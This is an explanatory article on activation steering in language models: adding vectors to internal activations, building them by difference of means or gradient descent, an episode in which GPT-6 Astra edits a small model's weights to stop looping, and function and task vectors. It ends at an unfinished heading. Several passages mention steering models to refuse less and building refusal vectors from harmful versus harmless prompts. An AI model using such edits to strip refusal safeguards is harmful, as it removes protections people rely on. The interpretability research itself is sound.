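# Activation steering with compact signals: how much a small edit to a language model's internal state can change its behaviour

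## What is activation steering, and what makes a signal compact?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes internally while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that training produced, stay the same. In the form discussed here, researchers run the model on one text (the source context), keep a small part of what it computes there, and insert that part while the model processes a different text (the target prompt). They do this to make models more or less likely to refuse requests, flatter users or bring up a topic, and to learn how models store information.

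The inserted signal is usually tiny compared with the model, but "tiny" can mean several things. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a model gets from a prompt to the next word.

### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently; one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers and d = 4,096 numbers in each activation (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

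Each layer works in two steps. Its attention heads, 32 of them per layer in this model, move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and for every earlier one, and brings in a weighted average of what those tokens hold. Later tokens are out of reach. Then a component called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their output to the list that is already there, as in the equations of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*:

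h′ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h for the next layer = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running total, called the token's residual stream, makes steering possible, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out. Because layers add to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 12 carries forward into layer 13 and every later layer.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Llama 3). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs, and a researcher can intervene in one run or in all of them.

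Researchers mostly use two measures of how far an edit has moved the output, log-odds and KL divergence. The log-odds of a behaviour with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, about −3 at 5% and about +3 at 95%. If only two tokens are considered, the log-odds are the difference between their logits. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over tokens before and after the edit. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it counts all changes, including unintended ones.

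### Adding a vector, or replacing one

The basic edit fits on one line, here in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*:

h ← h + αv

Here h is an activation, α is the steering strength, and v is the steering vector, which contains as many numbers as h. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers and whose vocabulary has two words, "party" and "wedding". Let the logit of "party" be the first number of the activation and the logit of "wedding" the second. On some prompt the model computes h = (2, −1, 2). The log-odds of "wedding" are then −1 − 2 = −3, a probability of about 5%. Now add v = (−1, 2, 2) at strength 0.5:

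(2, −1, 2) + 0.5 × (−1, 2, 2) = (1.5, 0, 3)

The log-odds rise to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. At strength 1 the activation becomes (1, 1, 4) and the two words are equally likely. At strength 1.5 the probability of "wedding" reaches 82%. Each extra half unit of strength adds 1.5 to the log-odds but raises the probability by varying amounts, which is one reason to prefer log-odds. The KL divergence from the unedited model is 0.12 at strength 0.5 and 0.86 at strength 1. The first edit also changes the third number from 2 to 3, but this has no effect in the toy model. A real model has further layers between the edit and the logits, so such a change may well matter, and the response to strength need not be this regular.

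Patching is an older, related technique that replaces an activation with one from another run, whereas steering adds to the existing activation. Lincroft and colleagues explain patching with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, the layer-20 activation of "Tower". The model now answers "Paris". This is equivalent to adding the difference between the two activations at strength 1. However, that difference has to be computed again for every target prompt, and patching erases whatever information the overwritten activation held. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher can add to the model's existing activations on any prompt, at any strength.

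The formula does not specify the layer, the token positions or the strength. No theory determines the layer in advance, so people search for it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried every layer at strengths −1 and +1, then tested nine strengths in a nine-layer window around the best layer. The search selected layers 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the behaviour, and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size.

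In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) add their vectors at every token after the user's prompt, while other researchers change the activations only at the prompt's last token.

The strength, α, is hard to set. If it is too low, the behaviour does not appear, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The raw value of α also means very little by itself, because activations differ in size between models. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, found that storing a Qwen model in a compressed number format increased the length of its activations from roughly 50 to roughly 430. Relative to the activations, a strength of 60 in that model was equivalent to about 7 in the uncompressed version, or 2 in a Llama model.

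### Weddings in GPT-2-XL

The first researchers to steer language models with added vectors found those vectors by optimisation, adjusting the numbers little by little until the model produced the text they wanted. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) instead computed the vector directly from the model's own activations on a pair of short texts. Its main test model was GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per activation.

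In their best-documented test, Turner and colleagues used the single word "weddings" as the source text. They ran the model on it, ran it again on an empty text padded to the same number of tokens, and stored the activations entering a chosen layer both times. The difference was the steering vector, or strictly a short row of vectors, one per token. They then gave the model the opening "I went up to my friend and said" and, at the same layer, added the difference at strength 1 to the activations of the first few tokens before letting the run continue. They found that adding the activations of the wanted text without the subtraction worked less well, presumably because much of any activation has nothing to do with the topic.

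They repeated this for each of the 48 layers, generating 200 continuations of 40 tokens each time, and counted how many contained at least one of nine words such as "bride", "married" or "honeymoon". The share rose from about 2% without the edit to more than 90% with the edit just before layer 6. The edit had an effect even at the first layer, and the effect declined after layer 6.

Counting words in continuations of a single opening line is a crude measure, because a continuation that only repeated "wedding" would pass. Some of the other tests address this. On a sample of 300,000 web documents, half of them containing wedding words, the edited model predicted the wedding-heavy documents better than the original model did, and the unrelated ones about as well. On ConceptNet, a benchmark of general knowledge, the right word was among the model's top guesses about as often as before. So the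 edit mostly changed the topic and left the model's other abilities intact, at least for this vector at this strength.

GPT-2-XL is a weak model by present standards, but the method also worked when Rimsky and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 Chat. Their main change was to average over many pairs of contrasting examples, where Turner's group had used one pair, so their vector is a difference of means.

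### Three senses of small

The wedding signal can be called small because it came from one word. A signal can also be small because it changes few numbers, moves the activation only a short distance, or is applied at few layers and token positions. These three properties vary independently.

A steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. On a 100-token prompt, the model computes 3,200 activations of the same size across its 32 layers, or about 13 million numbers, so the vector is 1/3,200 the size of the state it is meant to influence. Often, steering doesn't need even all 4,096 numbers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) set nearly all the entries of a refusal vector to zero and kept most of its effect.

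The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A useful measure of an edit's size is the length of αv divided by the typical length of the activations it is added to. Raj calls this ratio the relative dose, η. In the toy example, h and v both have length 3, so a strength of 0.5 gives a relative dose of 0.5, which is large. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of pushing models from English into Chinese, uses nearly the same ratio. It reports that many of the settings that worked were fairly modest, while large values more often came with broken text.

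An edit can also be applied to one layer or several, and to one token or all of them. Zhu and Zhu compared steering throughout a reply with steering only the last token of the prompt, and found that steering only that token often kept much of the effect. The edit can influence the rest of the reply in two ways. The edited activation remains available to the attention heads when the model computes later tokens, and once the first words of the reply have changed, the model continues from them. Their experiments do not show which of these contributes more.

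Edits of the same length can range from fully dense, changing every entry of an activation, to fully sparse, changing only one. Suppose the entries of a 4,096-number activation all have about the same size, s. The activation's length is then about 64s, since 64 is the square root of 4,096, and an edit with a relative dose of 0.1 has a length of about 6.4s. An edit of that length can shift every entry by about a tenth of its size, or shift a single entry by more than six times its size.

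Counting the changed entries is even more misleading in practice, because the entries of real activations vary greatly in size. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined two Llama 2 models in which a handful of entries are vastly larger than the rest. Setting only those entries to zero at one layer ruined the models' predictions, while setting the same number of medium-sized entries to zero did no measurable harm. Both edits changed few numbers, but the first removed a large part of the activation's length.

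Published steering methods combine the three kinds of smallness differently. The edit in *Rule vs. Consequence* is short, at 0.09 to 0.14 of the typical activation length, and touches only the last token of the prompt, but it isn't limited to a few entries. Zhu and Zhu also edit a single token in the setting that steers the fewest tokens, but they tried strengths from 0.01 to 10 times the mean activation length, and at the top of that range the added vector is much longer than a typical activation. They found that extra strength could partly make up for steering fewer tokens, so making an edit smaller in one respect may require making it larger in another. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) instead edits few numbers, spread over many layers. Turner and colleagues derive their signals from source text of a word or two and edit one layer and a few tokens. However,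 they usually multiply the entire difference between two texts' activations by 3 to 15, so the resulting edit is not necessarily short.

Even when a small edit, in any of these senses, changes behaviour a lot, the size of the change doesn't show what the edit did inside the model or what information the activations store. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared two edits on a task in which a model has to keep track of a changing state. One edit wrote directly to the part of the activation that the researchers had identified as holding the state, and it produced the intended next state 80% of the time. The other added a function vector, a vector that makes a model perform a task it was shown by examples, and it succeeded on 64% of new cases. The two edits could look the same from the model's answers alone, but the function vector's edit was more than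 twice as long and pointed in a largely different direction. The median cosine similarity between the two was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

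## How is a signal taken from one context so that it works on another prompt?

The activation of a single token contains much of the information the model has computed about the text so far, including its topic, language, format and likely continuation. Copying that activation into another prompt would carry over all of this information. To get a signal that works on other prompts, researchers have to isolate the part related to the behaviour they want, either by subtracting activations from one another or by fitting a vector directly to the desired output.

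### Subtracting activations

Turner and colleagues made their wedding vector from one contrasting pair of texts. Let x⁺ be a text with the wanted property, x⁻ a text without it, and h(x) the activation at a chosen layer and token. Then

v = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

Subtracting one activation from the other needs no training. It cancels whatever the two share but keeps every difference between the texts, including unintended ones. If x⁺ is a rude reply about trains and x⁻ is a polite reply about gardening, the vector will carry information about trains and gardening as well as rudeness.

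Contrastive activation addition, the method of Rimsky and colleagues, averages over N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, which is why the method is called difference of means. Suppose each pair's difference is the sum of a part b, which belongs to the behaviour, and an accidental part of typical length E, which varies independently between pairs. Averaging over N pairs leaves b unchanged and shrinks the accidental part to about E/√N, so 100 pairs reduce it to a tenth. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that recurs in every pair. If the rude replies are always shorter than the polite ones, the vector will also push towards short replies. The method therefore needs many pairs, and they should match in everything except the behaviour.

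Extracting a vector also requires choosing which token to read, which most steering papers treat as a detail of the set-up. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* builds a vector for answering in German from German questions and answers paired with their English counterparts, and reads the second-to-last token of the response. For refusal, the same thesis contrasts harmful instructions with harmless ones, without replies, and reads the tokens just before a reply would begin. The German vector therefore comes from text that already shows the behaviour, while the refusal vector comes from the point just before the behaviour would start.

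The type of prompt used to build a steering vector seems to matter less than one might expect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared seven types. Vectors from all seven steered in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly the best. With every type, though, the effect varied widely between test cases and was often the opposite of what was intended.

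### Fitting a vector by gradient descent

The other approach starts from the output. A researcher writes down a prompt x and a wanted answer with tokens y₁ to yₘ, adds a vector v (random at first) to the activations at some layer, and computes how improbable the model finds the answer:

L₊(v) = −Σ log P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; v)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the answer when v is in place. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, gives the gradient ∇L, which shows how the loss L would change if each entry of v rose slightly. The researcher then takes a small step of size r against it,

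v ← v − r∇L(v)

and repeats this until the loss stops falling. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the entries of v change.

A second loss can push an unwanted answer down:

L₋(v) = −Σ log(1 − P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁; v))

One loss is computed over a good answer and the other over a bad one. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the good-answer loss and 2.3 to the bad-answer loss, and at probability 0.1 these figures swap. Minimising the sum of the two losses therefore favours making the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely.

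One example can be enough to produce a vector that works on other prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) used vectors optimised on single examples to change safety-relevant behaviour in language models. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, adapted the idea of promoting one answer and suppressing another to models that describe images. These models tend to mention objects that aren't in the picture. Without steering, 53.0% of captions contained such an object. A vector optimised separately for each image lowered this to 47.8%. When they optimised a vector on one randomly chosen image and applied it to 500 others, the figure was 51.4%, plus or minus 3.1 points. Some of the effect carried over, but the average gain was smaller than the spread, so a badly chosen example may well give no improvement.

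Shi and colleagues therefore select the example by having the model answer each candidate question several times and choosing the question on which answer quality varies most. The model has less to gain from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. They also add a penalty that keeps v close to a reference vector computed from the image. Such a penalty makes sense because 4,096 adjustable numbers can fit one answer in many ways, not all of which will be useful on a different prompt.

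Gradient descent takes more computation than subtraction because it needs many forward and backward passes through the model. It also needs a written target answer. The optimiser searches for any vector that achieves the goal set by the example text, rather than taking one from the activations of a source context.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, considers gradient descent worth the extra effort, judging that the vectors it finds steer better than differences of means, damage text quality less and interfere less with other behaviours. Hewitt's experiments fit vectors with a likelihood loss like the one above, plus a KL-divergence penalty that limits how far the output drifts. Hewitt bases the assessment on two earlier studies and on a co-written comparison, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. That paper separates the form of an intervention, such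 as adding a fixed vector, from the estimator, the method used to find the vector's numbers. Methods with the same form but different estimators can perform very differently.

Other researchers rank the estimators differently. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* cites a study by Im and Li in which mean differences outperformed other constructions, and another by Pres and colleagues, which found contrastive activation addition weaker than earlier work had suggested. Part of the disagreement may come from the source texts, since the quality of a mean difference depends on the activations used to compute it, and researchers collect those in very different ways.

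### Reading before or after the behaviour appears

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested the choice of source directly. They kept the intervention the same, adding αv during generation, and changed only the text and the tokens from which v came. Their models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all in the versions trained to follow instructions. The targets fell into four families:

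- mentioning a given thing, such as cats or coffee (11 targets)
- a persona or style, such as angry, flattering or full of emoji (7 targets)
- refusing to answer
- giving readable but false or nonsensical answers

The steered models answered general questions unrelated to the target. Another language model judged each answer, which counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and was still normal, readable text.

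For the emoji target, the "prompt only" source was an instruction to answer in an emoji-heavy style, followed by a question. "Prompt and answer" added a reply full of emoji, and "answer only" used only the reply. Ye and colleagues took activations from each text, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. They turned these activations into vectors in up to five ways, including plain averages, differences of means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The scores below are success rates averaged over these methods and the four families.

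| Source text | Tokens read | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | all, averaged | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | all, averaged | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | all, averaged | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

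The best source does more than twice as well as the worst, which is the common method of averaging the activations of texts that show the behaviour. The order varies between models, and in Qwen the averaged prompt and answer did slightly better than the prompt alone. The overall score also gives the four families of behaviour equal weight, so refusal and nonsense, each the only behaviour in its family, make up half of it.

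These figures are higher than a user should expect in practice. For each source and each way of building a vector, Ye and colleagues tried many combinations of source layer, intervention layer and strength, and kept the best score, which is inflated by luck. If 100 settings all have a true success rate of 40% and each is tested on 50 questions, the best will score around 57% by chance. A single setting fixed in advance may therefore do much worse than the reported scores. The comparison between sources is more reliable, because all of them went through the same search. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one part of the questions and scored them on the rest, reading the prompt's last token still beat averaging the answer.

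Their explanation is that a vector works best when it comes from the moment just before the model produces the behaviour. If a text p is followed by a continuation a that shows the behaviour, they call the activation of p's last token an execution-boundary state. At that point the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it. Once part of a has appeared, the activations may still carry a record of the behaviour that one could perhaps detect, but that record may not make the model produce the behaviour again.

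The clearest evidence for this in the table comes from two rows that use the same prompt and the same last-token reading, and differ only in whether the answer is added. With the answer added, the average falls from 0.476 to 0.248.

To get closer to the boundary, Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that break off right before the target word. For dogs, one prompt contains an instruction to answer with a short sentence about dogs, several finished examples, and then a new answer that stops at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The word "dog" already appears several times in this text, which doesn't matter as long as the model is about to produce it again. Combining an instruction with examples gave the best source in all three models. Examples without an instruction did less well, perhaps because they don't always make clear what the model should do next.

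Averaging over a prompt and its answer works nearly as well as reading the prompt's last token. Ye and colleagues reconcile this with the account by arguing that a style continues throughout a reply, so halfway through an emoji-filled one, the model has used emoji and is about to use more. They therefore tested 16 tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, such as giving the opposite of a word, in which the behaviour ends once the answer is given. One set of sources ended just before the answer (for example, "small" as the opposite of "big"), while the other included the answer and was averaged over all tokens. Sources that ended before the answer steered far better in every model, although those containing the answer still had a small effect.

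That result fits the account, but the test changed several things at once. The sources that stopped before the answer also contained an instruction, worked examples or both, while the source with the answer contained only the word pair. The test also read different tokens from the two kinds of source. Some of the gap could come from these differences.

A further experiment stayed with the answer-based vectors and removed a part of them. Ye and colleagues computed a direction u from boundary states and subtracted from each answer-based vector v its component along u:

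v′ = v − (v·u / |u|²) u

Here v·u is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and v′ is at a right angle to u. For vectors averaged over prompt and answer, removing the u direction lowered success from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. Some of these vectors' effect therefore comes from a direction that also appears just before the behaviour. But they kept roughly 60% of their success without it, so much of the effect comes from other components.

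This account may not hold for every behaviour. Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues (2025), who studied a few persona traits, reached a different conclusion about source texts.

### Tail subtraction

Even an activation read at the right moment contains much that is unrelated to the target. At the end of "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", the model also represents a question about stress, an unfinished sentence and the format of a chat. To measure how much of the activation is unrelated, Ye and colleagues compared the last activation of the full prompt, which includes the instruction and examples about dogs, with that of the "tail" alone, which is the final question and the unfinished answer. The cosine similarity was 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama.

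Tail subtraction removes this shared part. For each prompt i,

sᵢ = h(fullᵢ) − h(tailᵢ)

with both activations read at the last token, and the steering vector is the average of the sᵢ (or their leading principal component). Both texts end with the same words, so the question, the sentence and the format largely cancel within each pair. What remains is mostly the difference made by the instruction and the examples. Mathematically this is still a difference of means. The improvement lies in the choice of x⁻, which matches x⁺ much more closely than a separately written negative example would.

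With simple averaging, the success rates were as follows. "No subtraction" means averaging the activations of positive examples only.

| Model | No subtraction | Ordinary negative examples | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

With PCA, tail subtraction also beat ordinary negative examples in every model, by 0.09 to 0.12. All of these comparisons again use the best scores from a search. The method works in all three models, but the measured overlap between full and tail activations doesn't predict how much it helps. Ye and colleagues say the gains are largest in Gemma and Qwen, where the overlap is highest, and take this as support for their explanation. With averaging, however, tail subtraction improved on ordinary negative examples by 0.20 in Llama and only 0.14 in Qwen.

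### GPT-6 Astra and the looping model

In November 2026, a steering vector built from eight short texts attracted a great deal of attention under the name "weight-space programming". In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, tripled. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that leading language models can read and write the weights of neural networks "natively".

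In its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, the small model got stuck repeating the same lines until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. This happened on 93% of the problems before the edit and on 33% after it.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's published logs. The first part of the procedure is an ordinary difference of means. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that goes round in circles. It ran all eight texts through Qwen, averaged the activations at one layer separately for the looping and productive texts, and subtracted the productive average from the looping one. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction u along which activations move when the model loops.

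Astra then built the correction into the weights. An MLP's last step is a weighted sum Σ aⱼwⱼ, in which the wⱼ are fixed columns of weights and the aⱼ are numbers that the MLP computes for the current token. In layers 15 and 19, Astra picked the 64 columns (out of 3,584) that contributed most to looping and replaced each by

wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u

Subtracting (u·wⱼ)u once would remove the column's component along u. Subtracting it six times reverses the component and makes it five times as large, so a column that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away. The MLP's output changes by

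−6 [Σ aⱼ(u·wⱼ)] u

where the sum runs over the edited columns. The expression in square brackets is a single number. The edited model therefore does the same thing as the original model with αu added to its residual stream, where α varies with the input.

Two weeks after the original post, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at UC San Diego showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is a special case of activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. Astra had in effect followed the standard method. They improved on it by training a second vector to set how strongly to steer in the same direction. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, had already objected that Astra did not rely on raw weights alone when it worked on Qwen. Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up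 to 50 batches of text or practice problems. In some of the other experiments Astra did use only raw weights, but those networks had at most 172,000 weights.

Even so, Barry found that the edit raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 7.0% to 50.9%. Astra's own tests indicate that the direction matters. On a mix of practice problems, the unedited model scored about 9%, and an edit along a random direction scored 12.5%. Removing the component along u from every column of the two layers raised the score to 33%, and the final edit reached 55%.

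Astra found u in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing columns and strengths. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest set of changes that would push looping tokens firmly away from u and leave productive tokens almost unchanged. The resulting edit used Astra's u, changed about an eighth as many weights, and scored 51.7%.

Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. Barry's figures show a smaller advantage. With the same method, a direction computed from Qwen's own looping and productive passages scored 47.8% on MATH-500, about four points lower than Astra's direction, but slightly higher on IFEval (60.4% against 59.7%). Invented pairs may have helped for the same reason as tail subtraction. Each pair contains the same reasoning with and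 without repetition, so the subject matter cancels out. In real output, productive passages come early and loops come late, so the difference between them probably includes whatever else changes over a long text.

The jump from 7.9% to 48.1% is weak evidence of added mathematical ability. Qwen3.5-0.8B comes with its thinking mode switched off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that in a re-run with thinking off and the same token limit, the unedited model scored 44–52%. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The vector removed an obstacle, which is much easier for a single direction to do than supplying a missing skill.

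The same fault also allows a comparison with gradient descent. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained a small set of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, produced with thinking switched off. The training signal was strongest at weights attached to a few internal numbers that hardly vary from token to token. If such a number is always close to 2.2, adding Δ to the weights that multiply it adds about 2.2Δ at every token, which amounts to a constant steering vector. To check this, Syed added a fixed vector in each of the first three layers of the original model. On 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model solved 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the trained weights and 11.5% with neither.

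The two repairs change the model's internal state in different ways. The vectors in one of Syed's edits are nearly at right angles to Astra's u, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10, and they act in the first three layers, long before layer 15. Syed's edits make the model finish early, while Astra's lets it think for a long time. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model solved 39.5% of MATH-500 with one of Syed's edits and 6.7% with Astra's, but with 32,768 tokens Astra's led by 52.1% to 45.7%. Adding a larger trained edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score to 62.2%, higher than with either alone.

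## How does one vector carry a task shown by examples?

The steering vectors described so far change a topic, a style or a habit such as looping. A task is more demanding, because the right answer depends on the input. Take this prompt:

hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →

Given several pairs of opposites followed by "big →", a language model will usually continue with "small". It infers the task from the examples, with no mention of opposites in the prompt and no change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning. Without the examples, "big →" doesn't indicate which word should come next. A vector that replaces the examples has to lead to "small" after "big" and "dry" after "wet", even though its numbers are the same in both cases.

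Two research groups found such vectors independently in 2023. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They averaged the last token's activation at layer 12 over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the last token's activation in a prompt without examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the parts of the model that supply the task information.

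### Finding the heads that matter

Information about the examples can reach the last token only through attention heads. GPT-J has 448 of them, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

Todd and colleagues first ran the model on intact prompts for a task, keeping only those it answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token. Call this average ā. They then scrambled the labels, so that the prompt might read "hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, big →". The format and the words survive, but the relation between inputs and outputs is gone, and "small" becomes less likely. Finally, they ran the scrambled prompt again and replaced the output of a single head with its ā from the intact prompts. The causal effect of that head is

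P("small" with the head restored) − P("small" without it)

If the probability of "small" is 10% on the scrambled prompt and 14% with one head restored, that head has an effect of 0.04. This method is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through one component.

They repeated the measurement for every head, averaged the effects over prompts and tasks, and took the ten heads with the largest averages. Most of these are in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the output words of the examples ("cold", "short", "late"). The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

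v(t) = Σ ā(t), over the ten chosen heads

The ranking averages over tasks, so the same ten heads are used for every task and only their outputs differ. Todd and colleagues used more heads for larger models, up to 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They added the vector to the last token at a layer about a third of the way through the model.

The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, forming past tenses, and forming plurals.

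| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vectors reached 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. All these figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten intact examples, so a vector that scores 57.5% preserves a little over half of what the examples achieve. Adding the average of the whole activation instead, as in the first test, gave only 9.5% in GPT-J at the layer used for the table.

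The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J almost never wrote the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7% of the time. The French vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence as well, so it seems to carry more than the one-word task in the examples.

### More than a list of likely answers

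A simpler explanation is that the vector only makes certain words more likely. The country–capital vector might raise the scores of all capitals, leaving the query word "France" to select Paris. To test this, Todd and colleagues converted each vector directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The country–capital vector's top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the plural vector gave plural nouns. The antonym vector gave words such as "lesser" and "negate", which relate to reversal but mostly aren't answers, and the French vector gave nonsense.

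They then optimised new vectors to produce the same probabilities as the originals for the top 100 tokens. If the word list were the whole explanation, the new vectors should work as well as the originals. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms and from 44.7% to 4.8% for French. For capitals it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the word list explains much of the effect there.

Vectors that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens did better on antonyms (39.6%) and French (42.0%), but worse on capitals (29.0%). These results are harder to interpret because a close match may simply recover much of the original vector. The probabilities put far more constraints on a vector than it has entries (4,096 in GPT-J).

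Antonyms also rule out the idea that the vector is a fixed step from one word's representation to another's. The relation works both ways, so if big + v = small, then small + v = big. Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so the step would have to be zero. Adding a function vector in the last layers has almost no effect, although a vector that directly raised the answers' scores should still work there. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation that later layers carry out.

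If vectors stand for tasks, one might hope to combine them. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and computed

(last item) + (capital of first item) − (first item) = capital of last item

where each bracket is a function vector. The sum gave the right capital, Paris in this case, 60% of the time, against 15% for a function vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. It beat the directly extracted vector on seven of eight combined tasks, though sometimes by very little. On three of the eight it also beat the examples. But for giving the opposite of the last word it reached only 7%, and for translating the last word into French 6%. The successes suggest that selecting an item and transforming it are partly separate steps in the model, but this doesn't hold for every transformation.

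### Task vectors read from a single position

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used an entire activation instead of searching for heads. They ran the model on a prompt with examples and copied the activation of the final "→" at one layer. They then ran the model on a prompt with only a new query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the copy.

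By the middle layers, the arrow's activation also holds information about the query before it. If the vector were extracted using the test query, it might carry the answer rather than the task. Hendel and colleagues therefore extracted it using a dummy query, such as "plum", and tested it on other words. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, the method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, compared with 10–20% for prompts with neither examples nor vector.

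The researchers also showed the model examples of one task while patching in the vector for another. The model followed the vector 77% of the time when the examples asked for the next letter and the vector was for turning letters into capitals, and 95% of the time when the examples gave past tenses and the vector was for "-ing" forms. In these cases the later layers relied mostly on the activation at the arrow, even though the conflicting examples were still in the prompt.

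A task vector is thus a whole activation that replaces another, while a function vector is a sum of selected head outputs that is added to the existing activation. This difference may partly explain why adding a whole averaged activation had so little effect in Todd and colleagues' experiment. Adding one full activation to another keeps the old contents and roughly doubles whatever the two share. Replacing the activation avoids both effects. However, the two experiments also used different tasks, layers and queries.

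### How the examples add up

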